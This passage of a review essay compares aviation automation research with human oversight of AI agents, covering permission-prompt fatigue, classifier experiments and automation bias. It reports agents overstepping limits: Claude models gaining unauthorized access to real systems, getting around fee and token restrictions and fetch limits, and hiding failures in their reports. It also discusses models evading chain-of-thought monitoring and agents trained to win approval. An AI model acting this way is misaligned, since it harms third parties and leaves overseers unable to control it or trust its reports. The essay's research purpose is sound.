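Under trust, Sellen and Horvitz also mention the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which junior crew were reluctant to challenge the captain of a KLM jet. This example complicates the co-pilot metaphor, because a human co-pilot is a qualified pilot who can land the plane alone and, as Tenerife showed, should speak up when the captain is wrong. An AI built on that model would sometimes have to oppose its user. Sellen and Horvitz partly allow for this by advising designers to consider when the AI should monitor the human, as a spelling checker does.

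Sellen and Horvitz also concede that human oversight doesn't always lead to better outcomes, since machines may be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. They would still keep a human in charge, partly because this makes explicit who is accountable. That is close to the converse of Billings's argument that whoever is responsible must have command. Their argument is riskier because, as they note, people already take the blame for the failures of badly designed systems.

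### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the strongest version of the case in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They believe that people who oversee AI agents start with the weaknesses found in pilots, and that the work of overseeing then makes them worse at it.

They argue that testing cannot cover everything an agent might do, because developers build agents to work in many settings without detailed instructions. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs, usually a user who is also trying to get a task done. Plans, tool calls and results arrive faster than anyone can review them. Users come to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing, and suffer approval fatigue, where they get so many requests for permission that they stop reading them. They also get less practice at finding evidence, weighing alternatives and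 doing the underlying task, so they become less prepared for the agent's rare failures as it improves.

This is Bainbridge's argument with a new last step. Developers often train language models on human feedback. If they treat a tired user's quick approval as success, training will favor whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs make the next overseer's job harder. An airliner's autopilot didn't learn from the pilot's inattention, so the flight-deck research doesn't cover this feedback loop. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem, not one that anyone has measured.

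Some of their evidence is about using AI rather than overseeing it. For example, they cite an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their slogan also obscures why people lose practice, which is that they delegate the work. An overseer who checked every step thoroughly would still be exercising judgment, though few users are likely to have the time.

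Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections:

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so today's problems may be temporary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and that training models to reason better has made them more likely to make up tools that don't exist or misreport what a tool returned. This reply works only if the difficulty of catching the remaining errors grows faster than the error rate falls.

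Employers have to change how they organize the work as well as improve overseers' tools, because no interface can make up for an exhausted or unqualified overseer. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that clearer explanations and fuller logs could give overseers what they need. But explanations can be wrong, they can raise trust when they shouldn't, and they help only readers who still have the attention and judgment to use them.

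Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that alignment, which means training AI systems to do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs is bound to fail some of them. They add that training that relies on the approval of worn-down users will reward the wrong behavior. They say the shift toward training on feedback from AI models makes human feedback an even less reliable corrective. But that shift also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because the loop needs human approvals to reach the training data.

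None of these replies compares the errors a complacent overseer lets through with those a good agent prevents, even though the students in Skitka's study did better overall with a fallible aid than without one. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly answer that some agent errors, such as deleting files or publishing private data, are harmful enough to outweigh many small gains.

### The argument they share

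None of these authors sets out the argument in full, and they stress different parts of it, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People pay poor attention to a process that seldom needs them, defer to a source that is usually right, lose track of events they aren't managing, and lose skills they don't use.
2. These weaknesses belong to people, so they appear whatever the machine.
3. AI systems that act on their own give people the job that automated cockpits gave pilots, which is to monitor, approve and take over.
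4. So people who oversee AI will fail in the ways pilots did, unless someone designs the system and the job to prevent it.
5. A human remains responsible for the outcome.
6. So a human should remain in command, and the system should keep that person involved and informed.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is too simple. Woods and Sarter themselves locate the source of error in the combination of person, machine and organization, rather than inside the person, and two of their three conditions for surprises are properties of the machine. Complacency in Parasuraman's experiments also depended on the job and the machine. Nova tested an automatic tool that showed people where their partners were, and found no surprises or extra workload, but the tool's users communicated less and stopped revising their strategy.

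This evidence better fits a weaker premise, that people bring the same tendencies to every machine, but the machine and the job determine which tendencies cause trouble and how much. That is reason enough to expect problems with the oversight of AI and to reject the assumption that adding a human makes a system safe, but it isn't enough to predict how often overseers will fail.

The premise supports some of Billings's corollaries better than others. If people lose track of what they aren't managing, overseers need to be involved and informed. If people make mistakes with any machine, it makes sense for the machine to monitor them in return. But the premise doesn't guarantee that anyone can build an AI system that is predictable, easy to monitor and open about its intent. Sellen and Horvitz call for more intelligible AI because today's models are so complex and sometimes produce plausible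 falsehoods. Because the corollaries depend on one another, an unpredictable machine would also undermine the ones the premise supports.

The premise about human weakness doesn't support the axiom that humans must be in command, and if anything counts against it. Similar doubts led the nuclear industry to automate its most urgent safety actions. To reach the axiom, the argument needs its fifth premise, about responsibility. For pilots, that premise came from the law. For AI, Mitchell and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires human overseers who can interpret, override and disregard the output of high-risk systems. They also observe that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do this. If people can't, Billings's principle of fairness becomes a reason to place the responsibility elsewhere.

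## Do people who oversee AI agents fail in the ways pilots did?

Billings worried in 1991 that if a machine kept asking its operator for consent, the consent would become perfunctory. Many software developers now work this way. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how users answer these requests and describes an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous one.

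### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. An automatic classifier, an AI model that checks actions before they run, judged the same commands.

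The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Adding the human to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943, an increase of less than one percentage point.

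A second checker is most useful if it catches what the first one misses, but the testers seem to have done worse on the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught about 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Parasuraman's volunteers declined in a similar way when the reliability of their automated routine stayed constant.

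Developers at work might do better than 13.6%, because the testers had no project of their own to protect and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do real harm. Each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the decline over a session reflects different testers at different points, not the same testers over time. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the fastest to click, that would explain part of the decline.

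The experiment also scored only the dangerous commands, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some idea of how often the classifier raises false alarms. An earlier version blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by the company's own staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, a worse result than in the experiment. Anthropic published the experiment while making the classifier the default for most customers, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

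People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised an agent that handled tasks such as email and purchases. Those who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's request and rejected the rest. But seven of the 18 actions went beyond the request, so participants met a problem every two or three prompts, while Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the old finding that people are poor at watching for rare events.

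### Why do people reject plans but not commands?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts; it earlier reported 93%. Most commands are safe and an attentive user would approve most of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when the agent presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time.

Several things probably explain the difference. A plan usually comes before the work begins, while the user is still thinking about the goal. It is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. A permission prompt interrupts the work and may give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks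 routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports.

A further 80 reports involved people who had turned the prompts off. This seems to be common. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue, so a permission system shouldn't treat them as a stable preference.

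The rejection rate suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show how well they judge them. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and nobody knows how many of the approved 61% were bad. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people do spreadsheet tasks both with and without a planning stage. Participants preferred having the planning stage and needed to refine the results less with it, but their finished workbooks were not notably different. The tasks were open-ended and the researchers hadn't planted errors in the plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether plan review catches mistakes.

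People also appear to check finished code more carefully than a single command, although they may become less careful with it over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. They approved the code in only 30.1% of their earlier reviews, but in 36.8% of their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

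Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code needs fewer comments, and all the main agents received updates during the period. Without a measure of code quality, the data can't show whether reviewers became complacent or responded reasonably to better code.

Experiments with an AI agent have reproduced the main sign of complacency, and the field data are consistent with it. But none of these studies repeats Parasuraman's comparison of constant and varying reliability.

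### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. They found four kinds of oversight work:

- A priori control: setting limits before giving the agent a task, for instance by listing things it must never delete.
- Co-planning: agreeing on an approach with the agent and breaking the task into small pieces.
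- Real-time monitoring: watching the agent work and stepping in if it goes wrong.
- Post hoc review: checking and correcting what it has produced.

This is close to the National Research Council's list of a supervisor's jobs, but the developers spent their effort differently from a flight crew. They talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely watched the agent while it was running. That would be negligent for a pilot, but it can be sensible for a developer, who can test, rewrite or throw away code before anyone relies on it. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which left less to watch.

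The developers relied on four shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd. And in areas they did not know well, they trusted the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

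Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to check. That seems fair, but each shortcut depends on something the developer may not have verified, such as whether the tests cover the requirement that matters. Some developers refused to take shortcuts on serious work. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly what the code did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, so the findings mostly describe early, heavy users at one well-resourced company.

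Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can't prevent an action that takes effect at once. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review code carefully don't necessarily review the agent's actions carefully. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance.

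Awareness of the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. These are all self-reports, and people may not remember accurately how closely they read a prompt.

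The survey also fits Woods's point that automation creates new work for the operator. Most of the developers (83%) said agents reduced their workload. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of the sample reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

### Checking the work and still missing the error

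Approving an agent's command without reading it is a failure of attention. People can also check the agent's work and still accept an error, which is closer to automation bias.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it contained an error but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it didn't guarantee correct code.

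Participants fixed 28 of the 71 errors that the check had missed. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than rely on the check, such as running the code again or asking the agent to look it over. But many of these extra checks could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the error in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant. Some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator also didn't recognize what the lost radio signal meant.

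Complacency disappeared in the laboratory when monitoring was the only task. Dissanayake's participants worked on one task at a time and still missed most of the errors, which complicates the comparison. They probably missed them because an error in code, unlike a gauge in the red that anyone can recognize, may be visible only to someone who thinks to test for it. Bainbridge described this problem when she wrote about operators who can judge only whether a computer's decisions look acceptable.

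Knowing the programming language seemed to help. Participants who rated themselves as beginners in it fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Seeing the agent fail visibly made no detectable difference overall either. People fixed 39% of the hidden errors before they had seen a visible failure in that round and 40% afterwards. The timing may matter, because they fixed half of the errors that came immediately after a visible failure but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The last figure comes from six people, so it is at most a hint that a failure makes people careful only briefly.

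Giving people better information doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser had added only two. For the final study, the researchers designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

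Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, found something similar with an AI writing assistant, which suggests text but doesn't act on its own. All 48 participants watched a video on how to use it, and for some the video also explained how it worked. The researchers occasionally planted mistakes in the assistant's suggestions. People who had heard the explanation understood the system better but left more mistakes in their letters. Explanations may need to be about the risk itself, like the briefing on automation bias that partly helped Skitka's students.

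Researchers have therefore reproduced the central symptom of automation bias with agents, which is that people accept the system's errors. But unlike Skitka's experiment, none of these three projects had a comparison group that worked unaided, so we don't know whether these people would have made fewer errors by themselves.

### Mode errors and taking over

Of the aviation findings, mode errors have the least evidence from AI agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 documented incidents involving AI agents. It discusses mode error as a precedent from human factors research, which studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Experiments that test for mode errors with agents are hard to find.

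The conditions for the same failures exist with AI agents. Claude Code has several permission modes, and some of a user's standing permissions lapse in one mode and return in another. If its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval without being told to. Changes that pilots hadn't commanded caused many of the surprises that Sarter and Woods collected. Claude Code's change should be easier to notice because a prompt appears, but a user who has left the agent running may not be there to see it.

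Kumar and colleagues found the reverse of this problem while building their spreadsheet tool. A single agent with instructions for both planning and carrying out the work sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while in planning mode. They solved this by using two agents, one for each job, and gave the user a prominent button for switching between them.

Evidence that users lose track of an agent's work and struggle to take over comes mostly from their own accounts. One developer in Dhanorkar's study wanted to change something as small as a font size and first had to spend "quite a bit of time" understanding the agent's code. Another said that once an agent had gone off course, the only solution was to stop it and start again with a new prompt.

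Bainbridge's argument applied to systems that can't safely stop. A developer can usually stop a coding agent safely, so few will face anything like the sudden handover on Air France 447. The exceptions arise when an agent is in the middle of something irreversible, such as moving money or changing a live database.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) comes closest to testing how well people take over from AI agents. It compared people who used coding agents with people who didn't. The agent users' code was more accurate at first, but they understood it less well. When everyone then had to extend their code, the agent users did no better than the others. Their higher-quality code should have been easier to extend, but their weaker understanding seems to have canceled that advantage. This is a real problem, but a much less serious one than a flight crew being unable to fly the plane.

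### Do people lose skills?

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an observational study of experienced doctors at several centers who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it.

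Critics objected that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and that the study covered only 19 doctors. They also noted that two related measures, adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, didn't decline significantly, although one would expect them to if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomized trial had found that this type of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to argue that doctors had come to depend on it. The AI marks suspicious areas on a screen and is not an agent, so even a solid result would apply only indirectly to people who oversee agents.

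Most of the experiments that people cite on deskilling measure whether beginners learn, not whether skilled people lose ability. *Brainrot* (2026) summarizes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly faster. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles, and those who had asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone. People who ask for help may be weaker to begin with, but participants' later skill was more closely linked to how much reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect depends on how people use AI, and that software can help them notice when they are handing over too much of the thinking.

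This evidence supports Bainbridge's fear about later generations of operators, but we can learn little from it about whether experienced developers forget how to program. The evidence on that question is mainly personal reports. One graduate student, for example, told Dissanayake and colleagues, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Pilots made much the same complaint for years, and when Casner and colleagues tested some of them, they found it only partly right.

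## Can an overseer understand and predict a system that learned its behavior?

Near the end of his 1991 report, Billings called artificial intelligence an exciting promise whose limits nobody yet understood. He expected "smart" systems to reach the cockpit slowly, after long trials in less dangerous settings, and to start with jobs such as managing an electronic library. He wrote that decision-making systems "should probably not be adaptable", because pilots need predictable automation and adapting would make it less predictable.

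Captains already fly with inexperienced copilots, who make decisions and adapt as they learn on the job. Billings acknowledged this, but thought a captain would have less confidence in a machine whose inner workings were less clear. He also noted that human behavior is hard to predict, but that aviation copes through training, standard procedures and regular checks. Pilots might come to trust a machine in a similar way, though he didn't pursue the idea. He favored software that offers pilots options according to rules they understand and leaves the choice to them.

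Unlike a copilot, a language model doesn't normally learn permanently from each job, because its developer fixes its internal settings when training ends. But its behavior depends heavily on the text it is processing, and the developer may replace it with a new version within months. The bigger difference from the cockpit software of 1991 is that nobody wrote out the model's behavior beforehand.

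### Hidden behavior and unwritten behavior

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Opacity makes it hard to tell what a system is doing or why. If the system learned its behavior, it is also hard to tell whether it is functioning properly, because no engineer specified what it should do in each situation.

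A system can be opaque without being unpredictable, and the reverse is also possible. MCAS was opaque to the Lion Air crew, but Boeing's engineers could have told them exactly what it would do. A coding agent may list every command it runs in plain text, yet neither its user nor its developer can say for certain what it will do next. A better display or manual can reduce opacity by passing on what somebody already knows, but there may be nobody who knows what a system that learned its behavior will do.

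Even so, written specifications did not make cockpit automation predictable to pilots. Some high-performance aircraft climbed so fast toward the selected altitude that pilots doubted the automation would level off in time. When they tried to slow the climb, they switched off the function that would have stopped it. Billings notes that the function had been working properly. He concluded that automation must both be predictable and look predictable. He also warned that as automation became more intelligent, pilots would find it harder to predict what it would do even when it met its specification, and harder to notice when it failed to meet it.

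A specification in the manufacturer's files was little help to a pilot in the middle of a climb, but engineers could use it to find out whether the software had failed or the pilot had misunderstood it. Instructors could use it to teach the part that pilots kept getting wrong, and accident investigators could use it to tell a broken component from a bad design.

AI developers publish documents similar to flight software specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, so an overseer can use them to judge afterwards whether an agent's action was wrong. But programmers write flight software to carry out its specification line by line and test it against each requirement, whereas these documents describe the aim of training, which a model may meet to varying degrees. They give no assurance that the model will behave as described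 next time, and if it doesn't, there is no faulty line of code to look for.

### What replaces a mode error?

Billings describes a 1976 incident report about a wide-body jet that came in to land with its autopilot in control wheel steering mode. The pilot was still flying by hand, but the autopilot was processing the pilot's movements instead of passing them directly to the controls. Just above the runway, the aircraft seemed to hang in the air with its nose 14 degrees up, and its tail struck the ground. None of the crew had noticed which mode the autopilot was in. Some airlines later disabled the mode on new aircraft.

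This is a mode error, which requires a system designed to have distinct modes. Engineers had created a limited number of modes, each with its own rules. The aircraft was always in a particular mode, so an investigator could name it, a display could show it and an airline could remove it.

The permission modes in Claude Code are also of this kind, but they belong to the software around the model. The model's behavior can shift without a change of mode. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, showed this with 64 short radiology cases. Each described a lump in the lung and a second, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest. When told to report everything clinically significant, four language models mentioned the second finding nearly every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the lump, they mentioned the second finding in 8% to 53%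 of cases, depending on the model.

A doctor who typed the narrower request would have no reason to think it had suppressed any findings. The wording worked like a mode that nobody had designed, listed or displayed. Shin used constructed cases and models that are now old, and at least one leading model in the wider study mostly resisted the effect. The study also suggests a remedy. In 24 scenarios, a separate model given an open-ended question recovered every finding that the narrow instruction had suppressed.

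Developers describe other variations in behavior as tendencies. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Knowing about these tendencies helps an overseer decide what to watch for. But no indicator shows when a tendency is active, the overseer can't switch it off, and it can affect one attempt at a task and not the next.

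A model can behave very differently across attempts at the same task, as one of the summer's incidents shows. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. If each run carried that risk, someone who watched five would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

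A rate like nine in 43 allows a limited kind of prediction. Engineers use similar figures to plan for component failures, and a company could use this one to decide that an agent should not have open internet access. But the rate applies only to that exercise under those conditions. It also doesn't help the person supervising a particular run. In Billings's scheme, that person should know the full range of normal behavior and treat anything outside it as a fault, but on this task the model's normal range included going out of bounds.

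### Working around a restriction

In October 2026 Anthropic described a milder set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have; Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, mentions an invented police tip. It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

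Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the summer's incidents. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment because Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The cases are examples, so they don't show how often Claude does this.

They do show a kind of failure that flight-deck experience does little to prepare overseers for. The crew of Air France 447 at least knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected. When Claude reached a limit in its fetching tool, it found another route to the page. Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, but an overseer watching for errors or stoppages would have seen this task going well.

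Cockpit automation can also persist when it shouldn't, like the autothrottle in Sarter and Woods's takeoff question. But the autothrottle repeats one programmed action, and a pilot who knows about this can disconnect it, whereas an agent can try something its overseer has never seen it do.

Agents are useful largely because they can get past obstacles, so training one to stop at every obstacle would not be a good answer. If a download site is down, the user probably wants the agent to try another, but if the site charges a fee, the user probably doesn't want the agent to get the file without paying. The difference is that somebody put the fee there on purpose. People usually recognize such barriers without instructions. A model has to learn the distinction from training, and its overseer can't be sure how well it has.

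The October cases also reveal a gap in Billings's requirement that each party know the other's intent. A flight plan contains the destination and the route, so a controller who has read it knows how the pilot intends to get there. A user who asks an agent for some data has specified the goal but not the method. Claude's overseers probably knew its goal in these cases, but they could not tell beforehand which limits it would treat as binding. Asking for a plan helps, but an agent often discovers an obstacle only after the user has approved the plan.

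Rijo reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in all its internal tests. Like the airlines' decision to disable control wheel steering, this removed a situation in which somebody would have had to predict the machine, but didn't make the machine easier to predict. A testing team can work without live web access for a while, but many customers want an agent because it can use the live web.

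### Can the agent explain itself?

An agent has one advantage over any autopilot because it can put its reasons into words and answer questions about them. The flight computers that Billings described would reject a wrongly formatted entry without telling the pilot what was wrong. At least on the surface, language models are much closer to the accountable automation he wanted than any system he had to work with.

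Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A person or another model can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They recommended investing in it alongside other methods, while accepting that some misbehavior would go undetected.

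There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps an overseer monitor it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this works better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that the advantage was substantial in almost every setting the company studied. It also suggests a trade-off in which a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power to run.

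All of this depends on the written reasoning being related to the real cause of the action. It might not be, because the model may be able to do the important reasoning without writing it down, or may be able to control what it writes.

In March 2026 the second possibility seemed remote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models could do little to shape their reasoning on request, and treated this as reassuring. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in AISI's *Loss of Oversight* and expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. By December AISI had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

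凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, describes the tests. Researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. The researchers also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words.

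People often solve problems without writing out their working, and a model that does so is not being deceptive. But if a model needs to write out its reasoning to work through a difficult plan, a reader has a fair chance of seeing the plan. The more a model can do without writing, the less a reader can infer from finding nothing suspicious in what it wrote. The results on models leaving things out of their written reasoning support a narrower conclusion, because the models were explicitly instructed to do so. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

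The trend may be hard to reverse, because it seems to follow from making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined how stages of development affect the same two abilities. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to model architecture had the same effect. Later training by reward, and training on text produced by other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover's post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathers further evidence and reaches the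 same conclusion about text prediction.

Capability and readability may be another of Billings's conflicting pairs, although developers have some choice in the matter. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its final answer. The training improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because of training against a monitor. It also helped with models that had not been degraded. Reasoning that predicts the answer well could still leave out an important motive, and the method has not yet been shown to work on the most capable agents, but it suggests that the decline in monitorability depends partly on what developers train for.

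Another response is that readable reasoning matters less if models behave better. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, notes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. That could well be a good trade overall, as cockpit automation was. But the overseer would then be in the position Bainbridge described, with rarer failures and less information when one occurs.

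An overseer can also ask an agent afterwards why it did something, but the answer is another product of the same learned system, and the agent may have no reliable access to the causes of its own behavior. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. A collision-warning system's explanation for an instruction to climb comes from the same rules that produced the instruction, but there is no comparable guarantee for a language model's explanation.

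It seems sensible to treat an agent's explanation like a witness statement, only some of which can be checked. If the agent reports that it changed two files, the overseer can check a log kept by separate software. If it reports that it chose one website because it was more reliable, the overseer can check whether the website is more reliable, but not whether that was why the agent chose it. Explanations are therefore most trustworthy about what happened and least trustworthy about why, which is what an overseer needs to know to predict the next action. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) similarly reports research indicating that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

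### Learning from tired approvers

Mitchell and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which training on tired users' approvals produces agents that are easier to approve and harder to check. One implication is that an agent's explanations may get more persuasive without getting more accurate.

This can happen without any developer wanting it, whenever a company measures approval but cares about correct actions that somebody has properly examined. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. In their account, the person giving approval can become the part of the reward system that the model exploits.

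Some evidence supports parts of the loop, but nobody has yet shown the whole loop at work. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots validated users' behavior more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering chatbots. They also cite agents that hid a failure by inventing a file or by substituting another source, without saying so, for one they couldn't reach. They argue that an agent able to predict what its overseer was unlikely to inspect could confine its problems to those areas.

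Autopilots of the kind Billings described had no such incentive, because their software didn't learn from the pilot. The pilots' behavior did change, through ordinary complacency. Billings reports that after altitude alerts had worked dependably for some time, pilots came to use them as their main reminder, although manufacturers had installed them as a backup.

The companies that make autopilots do want to please their customers, and commercial pressure can push an aircraft toward being easy to accept rather than easy to understand, as it did with the 737 MAX. But engineers and managers made the decisions that led there, left records and could later be questioned about them. When a model is trained on approvals, it can shift the same way without anyone deciding on it or noticing.

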